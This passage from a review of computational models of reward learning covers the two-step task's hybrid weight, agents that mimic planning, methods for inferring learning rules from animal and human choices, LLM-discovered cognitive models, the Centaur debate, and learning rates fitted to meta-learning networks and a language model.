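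### The hybrid and its weight

Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model, which Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, write as

Q(a) = wQ_MB(a) + (1 − w)Q_MF(a)

The mixing weight w is 1 for pure planning and 0 for pure model-free choice. It applies only to the first-stage choice, because there is nothing left to plan at the second. The softmax includes a bonus for repeating the previous first-stage choice.

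The model-free part is slightly more general than the agent in the table. It updates the value of the first choice by

Q_MF(a) ← Q_MF(a) + α[Q₂ + λ(r − Q₂) − Q_MF(a)]

where Q₂ is the stored value of the option chosen at the second stage. With λ = 1, as in the table, only the coin matters. With λ = 0, the first choice gains value by leading to an option that has paid well before, whether or not it pays this time. The median estimate of λ was 0.57.

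The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of participants had values between 0.29 and 0.59. The hybrid had a 92 per cent chance of being the most common of five candidate models in the population, although its estimated share was only 48 per cent.

As in the hybrid of Q-learning and actor–critic, a weight of 0.5 does not mean equal influence. The planner's values for A and B differ by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference between pink and blue. In the example, a reward therefore moves the planner's preference 0.4 times as far as it moves the model-free agent's. In the hybrid, the effect that ignores the transition and the effect that depends on it stand in the ratio

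(1 − w) : 0.4w

With w = 0.5, the model-free effect is two and a half times as large as the model-based effect, and the two are equal only at w = 0.71. The formula covers a single trial that starts from equal values, with λ = 1 and one learning rate for both parts, but it helps show how other kinds of learner affect the estimate.

### Model-free agents that seem to plan

Planning brings little benefit in the original task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports simulations in which a model-based agent with the best possible settings was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8 per cent. Random choice would be rewarded on 50 per cent. Animals tend to abandon a demanding strategy that brings so little benefit, so researchers who adapt the task for them increase the advantage of the better choice. Akam and colleagues studied a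 reduced version in which common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time and each second-stage state has one option. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

But in the reduced task, the model-free agent also showed a strong interaction between reward and transition, although its learning rule ignores transitions. The interaction arises from the agent's preferences before the trial. If pink is currently rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the agent picks A, the probability of a rewarded common transition is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and that of an unrewarded rare one is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 0.80. If it picks B, the total is only 0.20. A planner would repeat its choice after either kind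 of trial. These trials mostly follow the better choice, which a model-free agent usually values more already and will probably repeat anyway. In the original task, with reward probabilities of, say, 60 and 40 per cent, the totals are 0.60 and 0.40, and the distortion is very small.

The remedy is to add a regression predictor for whether the last choice was the better one. This removed the false interaction. The true planner still showed a clear interaction, though it was about a third smaller. When the payoffs drifted, the predictor also had to reflect how much better the choice was. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also show that fairly small design changes can make purely model-free agents produce the interaction.

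Fitting the full learning models should avoid this problem, because the fit follows the agent's values from trial to trial. But it can still mislead if the agent divides the task into different situations from those the experimenter had in mind. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that uses the place and result of the last trial as a cue. It learns separate values for A and B in each of the four possible situations (pink or blue, win or loss). It ends up choosing A after a win in pink or a loss in blue, and B otherwise. After a rare transition to blue and a win, it picks B, as a planner would, but it has only learned by trial and error which choice tends to win after each cue. In the reduced task, this fixed rule picks the better option on about 80 per cent of trials and wins on about 60 per cent, slightly more than the ordinary model-free agent.

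A regression on several past trials distinguishes this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas earlier trials also affect a planner's choices, with gradually decreasing strength. The regression does not readily distinguish a planner from a more sophisticated latent-state agent, which assumes that either pink or blue is currently the good state and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. If this agent starts undecided, one win in pink raises the probability that pink is good to 0.80, and a second win raises it to about 0.94. It then mostly chooses A when pink is probably good and B when blue is. It never computes where an action will lead, but it earned about as much as the planner and produced almost the same regression results. Only a direct comparison of fitted models separated the two, and it used simulations of 100,000 trials per agent. Akam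 and colleagues warn that real datasets are much smaller and that real subjects may follow neither model exactly.

Whether the latent-state agent is model-free depends partly on definitions. Akam and colleagues call an agent "model-based" only if it predicts the next state from the chosen action. The latent-state agent does not do this, but they accept that its beliefs are a kind of model of the world. An artificial network trained with a model-free algorithm has also produced choices that look model-based in this task.

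These strategies take time to learn, because an agent must experience many reversals to discover how the location of rewards predicts the better first choice. People who do 200 trials after careful instruction are unlikely to have learned them, but trained animals may well have. Limiting the training would help but would also limit the data. Another remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A begins to lead mostly to blue. The rule "after a win in pink, choose A" then fails, while a planner can adapt by learning the new transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task with transition reversals for this reason.

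### Planning two actions at once

Planners can also look model-free. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that people sometimes plan a whole sequence, such as "left, then left", and carry it out without checking where the first action took them. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this could produce the model-free pattern. Suppose someone chooses "left, then left", passes through the rare state and wins. They learn that this sequence leads to money, so they start the next trial with left again, as a model-free agent would. They are still planning, but their model links whole sequences to "money" or "no money" and leaves out the state in between.

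This explanation depends on there being only two results. Morris and Cushman therefore changed the payoffs to whole numbers from −5 to 5 and gave each second-stage choice its own end point. Connecting sequences directly to payoffs would now require 11 end states and 44 probabilities, so remembering each end point's current value is much easier. A sequence planner who reaches a valuable end point by a rare transition should then switch to the sequence that usually leads there, while a model-free agent should still repeat the first action.

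In two experiments, people still repeated first actions as a model-free learner would, but they also showed signs of choosing whole sequences. Choosing sequences therefore explains only part of their behaviour. The result is weaker evidence for model-free learning itself, because the design was meant to exclude sequence planning, and a planner that misunderstands the task can also look model-free.

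### Planning with a mistaken model

Feher da Silva and Hare had set out to study habits, according to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of their project. They found that rewards sometimes had negative effects, which neither kind of learning could explain, and concluded that participants had misunderstood the task.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), a poster on the same work, describes simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One of them learns faster after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they regarded rare transitions as flukes. If the values again start at 0.5 and the inverse temperature is again 5, a win after a common transition raises V(pink) to 0.9, and the agent repeats A with probability 0.69. A win after a rare transition raises V(blue)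 only to 0.6, and the agent repeats A with probability 0.45. After a loss, the probability is 0.31 if the transition was common and 0.55 if it was rare. Averaged over the two transitions, the agent repeats its choice 57 per cent of the time after a win and 43 per cent after a loss. This difference looks like a model-free effect of reward, although the agent stores no values for A and B. By the ratio given earlier, a hybrid with w = 0.81 and a suitable inverse temperature would produce the same four probabilities.

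Another simulated planner believes that one of the two characters is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. If B is the unlucky one, its preference for A is

Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.55V(pink) − 0.05V(blue)

This agent picks A most of the time. A win in pink makes it much more likely to repeat A, while a win in blue makes almost no difference. On average, then, rewards seem to strengthen the preceding choice. The standard analyses classified both planners as hybrids.

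Feher da Silva and Hare then tested 45 people on tasks that kept the original probabilities but used a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship to explain the rare transitions. They compared the fitted weights with those from Daw and colleagues and from a replication in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016).

| Task | People | Lower quartile of w | Median w | Upper quartile of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
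| Original | 17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Replication | 206 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 24 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The interaction between reward and transition was about six times as large with the stories as in the replication. That is a big difference for a change of wording, and hard to reconcile with the idea that w measures a stable balance between planning and stored values. However, the groups came from different studies, and besides correcting misunderstandings, the stories may have encouraged people to plan. Someone who understands the task perfectly could still rely on stored values when planning seems too much effort.

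In the spaceship task, different first-stage pictures could have the same meaning, and a simple model-free learner should credit a reward only to the picture it chose. But the remaining effect of reward was about as strong when the next trial showed a different picture with the same meaning, which fits planning with a mistaken model of the task better than it fits stored values. The best-fitting hybrid model also failed to reproduce how choices depended on the previous four trials.

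Part of that failure may come from directed exploration, in which people choose options partly to learn about them, rather than from the balance between planning and stored values. Gijsen and colleagues found signs of this exploration in the story tasks when they reanalysed these data together with two other datasets. The standard hybrid model does not include it. A model that assigns value to information described the story tasks better, though it did not fully capture the exploration, and the two models scored about equally on the other data.

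There is still evidence for model-free learning. Ding's doctoral thesis at Caltech addressed these doubts with brain imaging of a large number of participants and found both model-free and model-based learning signals. The model-free signals may have little influence on choice, so the result is compatible with a model-based weight near 1 in people who understand the task well.

### Weights that change during a session

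The hybrid also assumes that w stays the same from the first trial to the last. Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, dropped that assumption in a model called a mixture-of-agents hidden Markov model. Several learning rules ("agents") run side by side throughout the session. The subject is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own set of weights on the rules, and it can move from one state to another between trials. The probability of choosing y is proportional to

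exp[Σ_A β_A(z) Q_A(y)]

where Q_A(y) is the value that rule A gives to y, and β_A(z) is the weight of that rule in hidden state z. The fit estimates the weights, the learning rates and the probabilities of moving between states, using only the choices and their outcomes. A change of state alters how much the subject relies on each rule but doesn't reset what the rules have learned.

Venditto and colleagues applied the model to 20 rats, which chose between two ports and then went to whichever of two outcome ports lit up. Each choice led to its usual outcome port 80 per cent of the time. One outcome port gave liquid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped unpredictably. The model included model-free and model-based reward learning, a bias to the left or right, and two tendencies that ignore reward. One is to repeat or avoid recent choices. The other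 is to return to or avoid recently visited outcome ports, taking into account which choice usually leads there.

Over the whole session, the rats' behaviour looked mostly model-based, but the new model divided it into stages that typically followed the same order. Early in a session, the rats explored in a model-based way, making choices that would take them to the outcome port they had not visited recently. They then relied on what they knew about rewards, and towards the end they became less engaged. The inferred states also predicted changes in response times and in neural activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, although neither was used to fit the model.

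A fixed weight would have hidden this progression. Suppose a rat avoids recently visited outcome ports with a weight of −0.6 for the first third of a session and returns to them with a weight of 0.3 for the rest. The average is zero, so a model with fixed weights could suggest that the rat had no such tendency. Similarly, if a rat's choices become more random near the end of a session, fitting fixed weights lowers the estimate of how strongly the rat followed rewards for all of it.

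Another reason for building the model was that it might reveal periods of model-free control in animals that look model-based on average. It did not reveal a trade-off between model-free and model-based control, as one of the reviews published with the first version of *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning* points out. Another reviewer noted that, on simulated data, the method recovered changes in the weights over time well but the individual parameters less precisely. The same reviewer asked whether the weights were meant to describe competing circuits in the brain or only the resulting behaviour, and doubted that the recordings supported a distinction between the later two states.

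Letting the weights change also doesn't help if the mixture leaves out the strategy the rats are using. The rats' task closely resembles the reduced task of Akam and colleagues, in which a latent-state agent looks like a planner, but the mixture includes no latent-state agent. The behaviour that Venditto and colleagues call model-based exploitation could therefore be a trained response to where rewards have recently occurred.

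### What the weight measures

If an agent combines the hybrid's two strategies, w measures the combination. For any other agent, w mainly reflects how much a reward changes the next choice regardless of the transition, compared with how much the reward's effect depends on the transition. For this reason, the planner that learned less from rare transitions would receive a weight of about 0.81, which suggests that about a fifth of its control was model-free, though it used no model-free values.

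Even a weight of 1 does not show that an agent plans when it chooses. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) describes a learner that uses its knowledge of the transitions after the reward arrives. If it wins in blue, it raises the stored value of B, the action that usually leads there, even if it had chosen A. On the next trial, it only compares the stored values. In the reduced task, where each state has one option, this learner's value for B always equals the planner's V(blue), and its value for A equals V(pink). The planner's preference for B is (0.8 − 0.2) times the difference between those values. Choice data from that task therefore cannot distinguish a planner with an inverse temperature of 5 from a retrospective learner with one of 3, because both make every choice with the same probability.

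Doody and colleagues looked for evidence in ratings. In their task, the colour of a first-stage option determined where it led, and its shape was irrelevant. After each trial, participants rated how rewarding one of the shapes was. In the 26 people analysed, a shape's rating depended on the reward that had followed it and also on whether the transition had been common or rare, which suggests that knowledge of the task had changed a stored value. Daw and colleagues had suggested similarly that a model-based critic might train a model-free actor, because activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers usually associate with model-free prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions in proportions that matched people's choices.

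The weight also depends on how useful planning is in the task. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, varied this for 140 people and found that it influenced which strategy they used. This matters for clinical studies that use the task to examine obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling disorder. If patients have a lower w than healthy people, they may plan less, or they may have understood the instructions less well or paid less attention to rare transitions. Giving both groups a story that explains the transitions, and checking that they have understood it, would make any remaining difference in w much better evidence about planning.

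## Recovering the learning rule without a fixed list of models

The methods described so far compare rules that researchers wrote down in advance, and one of these rules always scores best, even if the agent follows none of them. Other methods estimate the rule from the agent's recorded behaviour. Some use a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and others use neural networks or computer programs that can express almost any rule. A more flexible method is more likely to be able to express the agent's rule, but it can also express more rules that fit the same choices.

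### A policy that changes from trial to trial

In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020) analysed 6,000 training trials from each of 13 mice. A striped pattern of varying contrast appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to report the correct side. The mice began at chance and ended above 70 per cent correct.

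The model describes a mouse's policy with two numbers, a bias weight and a stimulus weight:

P(right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w_bias − w_stim s)]

Here s is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left. A mouse with both weights at zero guesses, and one with a large stimulus weight follows the pattern. After each trial, both weights change by a learning step plus random noise. The learning step is a policy-gradient (REINFORCE) step:

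step in weight k = α_k (r − b_k) e (1 − P) x_k

P is the probability of the choice the mouse made, and e is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn. The input x_k is 1 for the bias weight and s for the stimulus weight. The rule subtracts a baseline, b_k, from the reward. In the simplest version b_k is zero, so the mouse learns only from rewarded trials.

Suppose the bias weight is 0, the stimulus weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and a pattern with contrast 0.5 appears on the right. The mouse turns right with probability 0.62. The table shows the step in the stimulus weight.

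| Baseline | After a correct right turn | After a wrong left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.019 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.009 | +0.016 |
| −0.5 | +0.028 | −0.016 |

A positive baseline makes the mouse less likely to repeat its mistakes, and a negative one makes it more likely to repeat them. The baseline doesn't change the average step, which is about 0.012 in all three rows, so its effect appears only in how the mouse reacts to individual trials.

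To fit the model, Ashwood and colleagues found the most probable path of both weights across all trials, given the learning rates, baselines and noise levels, and then adjusted those settings to make the record more probable. They measured how much of each inferred weight change lay along the direction given by the learning rule. The average was 30 per cent for the simplest rule, with one learning rate and no baseline, and 92 per cent when each weight had its own learning rate and baseline.

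The 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The measure uses squared distances, so a step backwards along the learning direction counts as much as a step forwards. With only two weights, changes in random directions would average 50 per cent. The inferred changes also depend partly on the rule assumed in the fit. The result is better evidence against the simplest rule than for the more complex one.

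One conference reviewer of *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (NeurIPS, 2020) thought it a very strong assumption that the mice followed some form of REINFORCE, and asked for a comparison with common value-learning models. Another suggested that a tendency such as win-stay-lose-shift might explain how the mice responded to errors. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that separating learning from noise depends crucially on assuming the right rule. They report that AIC can help identify that rule, but AIC can only compare rules that someone has fitted.

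### Policy learning and value learning in nine mice

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) compared policy learning with value learning in a simpler task. Nine thirsty mice heard a tone and, a second after it ended, received a drop of sweetened water whatever they did. Over several hundred trials, they learned to start licking before the water arrived, and so collected it sooner.

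The two models had the same number of free parameters, and both predicted how much each mouse licked between the tone and the water. In the value model, licking increases with the reward the mouse expects. In the policy model, a REINFORCE rule directly adjusts the tendency to lick, according to how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with its recent average. The policy model fitted better, by an average of about 253 units of log-likelihood over roughly 1,000 trials per mouse. Its fit also depended less on the exact parameter values.

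But the models also learn from different signals. The value model learns from the reward, which was always three microlitres of water. The policy model learns from the collection time, which shortened as the mice improved and is closely related to the licking that both models had to predict. This difference could account for some or all of the policy model's advantage. Giving the value model a reward that is worth more when the mouse collects it sooner would make the comparison fairer.

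### Replacing the formula with a network

In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) kept the two policy weights but replaced the formula for the learning step with a neural network. The network takes the current weights, the stimulus, the choice and the reward, and outputs the change in the weights. A second version adds a recurrent network, so that earlier trials can also affect the size of the step. The method recovered the main features of the rule from simulated agents that learned by REINFORCE, and was more accurate with more data.

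Liu and colleagues then trained the networks on pooled records from mice doing the same wheel-turning task and tested them on mice left out of the training.

| Model | Log-likelihood on the held-out mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Learning network without memory | −60,360 |
| Learning network with memory | −59,892 |

The best network improves the log-likelihood by only about 1 per cent, but the difference is consistent across mice. The network with memory changed the weights more after a run of rewarded trials, which the REINFORCE formula cannot do. The networks also updated the weights differently after left and right choices. Errors lowered the stimulus weight, as they would in REINFORCE with a negative baseline. When Liu and colleagues did not allow the baseline to be negative, the log-likelihood fell to −68,532.

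A negative baseline means a choice can grow stronger without reward, as in the habit process Collins proposed for people. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the cause is perseveration, forgetting or an error in their model.

They also found that training the same network from different random starting points gave similar likelihoods but somewhat different learning rules. The main features appeared each time, so they are more trustworthy than the exact shape of any one rule. Pooling the mice is another limitation. Mice that learn quickly have more runs of rewards, so part of the apparent effect of past rewards could come from differences between mice. Geadah and Pillow (2025) study individual mice in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making*. The formula for choices is also still fixed, and the method did much worse on simulated agents that multiplied their inputs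 together.

### Networks small enough to read

A recurrent network can also replace the whole model, including the formula for choices. It takes the last choice and reward as input, updates the activity of its internal units and outputs a probability for each next choice. Training adjusts the network's connections until these probabilities match the animal's choices as well as possible. The connections then stay fixed, and the changes in the units' activity describe how the animal learns.

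Large networks spread this information over many units, which makes them hard to interpret. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks with only one to four units. These small networks often predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than classical models did.

A network with one unit can be read from a graph. In a task with two slot machines, the unit's value determines L, the log-odds of choosing B. The researcher plots how much L changes on a trial against its value before the trial, with a separate line for each combination of choice and reward. For comparison, take the Q-learner described earlier in which the value of the unplayed machine also fades. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 5, its lines would be:

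| Trial | Change in L |
|---|---|
| B, reward | 1 − 0.2L |
| A, reward | −1 − 0.2L |
| Either machine, no reward | −0.2L |

If the fitted network's line is higher for an unrewarded B than for an unrewarded A, the animal perseverates. If a line is curved, the effective learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is. The researcher does not need to anticipate either possibility before fitting the network. But the graph cannot show whether the animal corrects errors or keeps an average, because both produce the same lines.

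With two units, the graph becomes a plane covered with arrows, and with more than two it is hard to draw. A few units may also be too few to predict behaviour well. On the mouse training data, Liu and colleagues found that an eight-unit network that predicted choices directly reached a log-likelihood of −60,564, hardly better than REINFORCE, and networks with one to four units did worse. Such networks may suit this data less well than data from a bandit task, because the mice were learning a new task over thousands of trials.

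### Programs written by a language model

A learning rule can be easier to read as a short computer program than as a network. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for such programs. Each program takes the last choice, the last reward and a set of stored numbers, then returns updated numbers and a probability for each option. The stored numbers can represent different things in different programs.

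The search repeats three steps:

1. The language model edits an existing program.
2. The system fits the new program's parameters to each subject and scores its predictions, normally on sessions that the fit did not use.
3. Programs with better scores become more likely starting points for later edits.

After 100,000 steps, the search starts again, and the language model now aims to simplify the programs. The system discards any program whose score falls below a set minimum. Kasenberg and colleagues ran the search on data from half the subjects in each dataset and tested the results on the other half.

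The table compares the most accurate programs with the best hand-written model and with a recurrent network. The figures are percentage points in the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the subject's choice.

| Task | Advantage over the hand-written model | Advantage over the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.5 | No significant difference |
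| Flies, two odours | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.2 |

These programs were long and repetitive. The simplest programs from the second stage were less complex on average than the hand-written models, and nearly all of them still predicted better.

In the human task, people pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. The programs appeared to update the value of the chosen key with the delta rule. Kasenberg and colleagues removed or simplified each operation in turn, and found that they could replace this update without loss by overwriting the old value with the latest reward. That is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1, which is also how Collins and Frank modelled working memory. The values of the other three keys moved gradually towards a running average of recent rewards.

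Together, the two updates make an odd prediction. Suppose all values and the running average start at 50, and a person presses the same key twice, getting 40 points the second time. The table compares a first reward of 80 points with one of 20, assuming that the running average moves a fifth of the way to each new reward and that the other keys' values then move a tenth of the way to the average.

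| First reward | Value of the pressed key | Value of each other key | Value of the pressed key under a delta rule with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 48.8 | 37.5 |

Under the delta rule, the larger first reward makes the person more likely to press the key a third time. In the discovered model, it makes them less likely to, because the second reward has erased the first from the pressed key's value, but the first still raises the values of the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this with a regression on the data and found that the latest reward from a key encouraged people to repeat it, while rewards from two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch.

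Two of the programs also had an unusual form of perseveration, in which the choice trace for a key drops to zero as soon as the person presses another key. The data supported this too. After a run of presses on one key and a single press of another, the chance that people returned to the first key rose with the length of the run up to about five presses, then fell for longer runs. With an ordinary choice trace, it would keep rising.

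These patterns come from the same dataset that produced the programs, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction confirmed in a new experiment. The recurrent network also still predicts the human choices better than the programs do, so the programs miss some of the structure in those choices. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match the brain's mechanism.

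In the rats' two-step task, most programs contained both model-based and model-free values, but removing the model-free ones usually made little or no difference to the fit. Familiar components like these are likely to appear even when they barely improve the fit, because the language model can draw on the research literature and some of its instructions suggest doing so. The search is therefore still biased towards ideas that researchers have already had, even though it has no fixed list of models.

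### Checking that a program is a possible learner

A program can also score well in ways that no learner could. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) added two kinds of check to a similar search.

A validator tests each program before it is fitted. It rejects programs that give different answers to the same input or that use the person's actual choice to predict that choice. It also changes the data from later trials and rejects any program whose predictions for earlier trials change as a result. A separate component looks for parameters that are strongly correlated with each other or that hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to remove or combine them. The simpler program replaces the original if its BIC is about as good.

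Kwon and colleagues tested the two checks on two-step data from 548 people, starting the search from a model-free learner. With both checks, the average BIC over five runs was 221, and the runs differed little. Without either, the average was 158, apparently a much better fit, but the runs varied widely. About 18 per cent of the accepted programs also gave inconsistent answers, and 2.5 per cent used the choice they were supposed to predict. Kwon and colleagues suggest that such violations may produce artificially good scores.

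They also applied the method to a task with three options, in which the best option changed every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people with separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The discovered model has a single learning rate and makes the values of unchosen options decay. The apparent learning asymmetry in such tasks may therefore reflect forgetting, as well as the perseveration discussed earlier. The discovered model also predicts that people will take longer to switch to the new best option if they have not chosen it for a long time, which an experiment could test.

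The checks rule out impossible learners but leave many possible ones. Low correlations between parameters also do not guarantee that the parameters are identifiable. Parameter recovery on simulated data would test identifiability more directly.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a much larger flexible model. Binz and colleagues built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than ten million human choices. It predicts a person's next choice from the transcript of the session so far. Its developers consider it a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

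Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that accurate predictions do not show that a model works the way people do. Centaur's developers trained it to match human choices, so we should expect a good match, and systems with very different internal processes can produce the same choices.

To support this, they gave five other language models information about the rewards in the two-step task, without training them on human choices. They estimated each model's choice probabilities by asking it to make every decision 150 times. For the best and worst of these models and the published comparisons, the table converts the average log-likelihood into the typical probability each assigned to the person's actual choice.

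| Model | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with task information | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with task information | 0.56 |
| Hybrid of model-based and model-free learning | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.53 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that Centaur's fit is not special. They acknowledge that the figures are not strictly comparable, because Centaur's come directly from its output probabilities and not from repeated sampling. More seriously, they gave the rival models the reward on the current trial, which a person does not know when choosing. When they removed it, Llama 4 Maverick fell to 0.51 and GPT-5.1 to 0.50. The rival models had therefore relied on the kind of leak that Kwon and colleagues' validator is meant to prevent, so the experiment does not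 show that an untrained model can predict people about as well as Centaur.

The logical objection does not depend on that experiment, and Centaur's other successes do not answer it. In simulations, Centaur reproduces the range of human behaviour from mostly model-free to mostly model-based. This is a better test than predicting the next choice, because Centaur has to generate whole sessions, but a different mechanism could also pass it. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions also correlates with how long people take to respond. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty comes entirely from the predicted choice probabilities, so any model that predicted choices equally well would show the same correlation.

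Da Pelo and colleagues go further and argue that Centaur lacks the mechanisms that people use in the task. In their view, it does not learn from feedback, because its weights stay fixed during a session, and it does not plan, because it has no explicit component that combines transition probabilities with values. But the network of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues learned from rewards through its activations while its weights were fixed, and Centaur could do the same as it reads a transcript. It could also compute something equivalent to planning without a separate component for it. Neither Centaur's accurate predictions nor its architecture alone can therefore establish whether it learns as people do.

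### A ceiling for simpler models

A flexible model shows how much of the behaviour is predictable, even if its mechanism is unknown. If it predicts new data much better than every simpler model, the behaviour contains a regularity that none of the simpler models captures. Ranking the simpler models by AIC or BIC would not reveal this.

In the two-step task, for example, the hybrid of model-based and model-free learning improves on guessing by about 0.08 in log-likelihood per choice, while Centaur improves on guessing by about 0.18. The hybrid therefore achieves less than half of the improvement known to be possible, yet most conclusions about planning in this task depend on it. The hybrid's parameters came from a version of the task with a different story, so fitting it to the new participants might narrow the gap.

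The comparison also shows where more work on simple models is likely to help. In the four-option human task, the recurrent network beat the hand-written model by about 6.7 percentage points, and the best programs came within 0.9 points of the network. In the rats' two-option task, the programs and the network were only about half a point better than the hand-written model. If they are close to the best prediction possible, the remaining errors come mostly from randomness in the rats' choices or from something the record does not contain. A simple model that predicts as well as possible could still have the wrong mechanism.

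The ceiling is only an estimate, because a better model may exist and a flexible model needs a lot of data. In the monkey dataset, the recurrent network predicted worse than the hand-written model, probably because there were too few trials to train it. The program search improved on the hand-written model by storing novelty separately from expected reward. A researcher who had used the network's performance as the ceiling would have wrongly concluded that the hand-written model left nothing to explain.

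## Comparing behavioural conclusions with a learner's internals

A researcher who fits learning models to an animal's choices usually cannot check the result directly. With an artificial agent, the researcher can record every activation, change some of them and run the agent again. Agents that learn from reward while their weights stay fixed are the most useful for this purpose, because everything they learn within an episode must be in their activations or their input text.

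### A network that looked like a planner

In 2016, Wang and colleagues gave a recurrent network a version of the two-step task. Each first choice led to its usual second-stage state 75 per cent of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The more rewarding state varied at random between episodes of ten trials, but the transition probabilities never changed. The researchers trained the network with a model-free actor–critic method and then froze its weights.

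With its weights frozen, the network showed the planner's pattern of choices. After a reward, it tended to repeat its choice if the transition had been common and to switch if it had been rare. The standard analysis would therefore classify the network as model-based, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Both descriptions can be correct, because the rule implemented in a network's activations can differ from the algorithm that adjusted its weights.

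The network may still not have planned. Wang and colleagues suspected that it followed a model-free rule with a richer set of states, like the agents that Akam and colleagues had simulated. One of these, the latent-state agent, tracks only which second-stage state, pink or blue, is currently good. Such a rule would suit this network because the transition probabilities never changed in training, so the weights could store a fixed first choice for each good state.

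*What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) argues that the activations of such networks represent beliefs about the current task. In one experiment, one slot machine always paid and the other never did. An ordinary network kept its activations from one pull to the next. A comparison network lost them after each pull, but from the second pull onwards it received the identity of the paying machine as an input. Both networks won 9.5 times out of 10 on average, guessing once and then choosing correctly.

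Alver and Precup conclude that the ordinary network carries forward a belief about which machine is good, but they compared only performance and did not examine the activations. Win-stay-lose-shift would also win 9.5 times out of 10 on this task. Alver and Precup also say that a network needs a model of the transitions to update its beliefs, which would explain the planner's pattern in the two-step task. But in that task, the payoffs in pink and blue are enough to work out which state is good.

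### One training algorithm, several acquired rules

Wang and colleagues also fitted the delta rule to a network's choices, as a psychologist might with a person's. The network played two slot machines whose payoff probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. BIC favoured a model with a separate learning rate for each block of ten episodes, and the fitted rates were higher when the payoffs changed quickly. The same analysis of a simulated delta-rule learner correctly found a single rate.

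The fitted learning rate summarised a process in the network's activations that adapted to how quickly old outcomes became irrelevant. Using this process, the network earned more reward than a delta rule with the best fixed learning rate. Adding a proportion of random choices to the fitted model improved the fit further, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the network was not following the delta rule exactly.

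The same training algorithm produced different rules when the training tasks changed. Some networks trained on pairs of machines whose payoff probabilities always added to 1, so a payoff from one machine was also evidence about the other. These networks did better than other networks on such pairs, but worse on machines with unrelated payoffs.

Another network faced eleven options. Nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1. The amount paid by the last option showed which one paid 5. The network learned to take this informative option first, even though it paid an average of 0.55 and a random pick from the other ten would have averaged 1.40. It then chose the option that paid 5 on each of the remaining four trials. The rule a network learns therefore depends on what its training tasks have in common.

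### Learning rates fitted to a language model

Researchers have used the same fitting methods on language models. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 play slot machines in four imaginary casinos, with 24 visits to each, and repeated the game 50 times. The best-fitting version of the delta rule had a learning rate of 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones. When they also showed Claude the payoffs of the machines it had not chosen, the asymmetry reversed for those machines. When they told Claude that someone else had made a choice, one learning rate was enough to describe what it learned from that choice.

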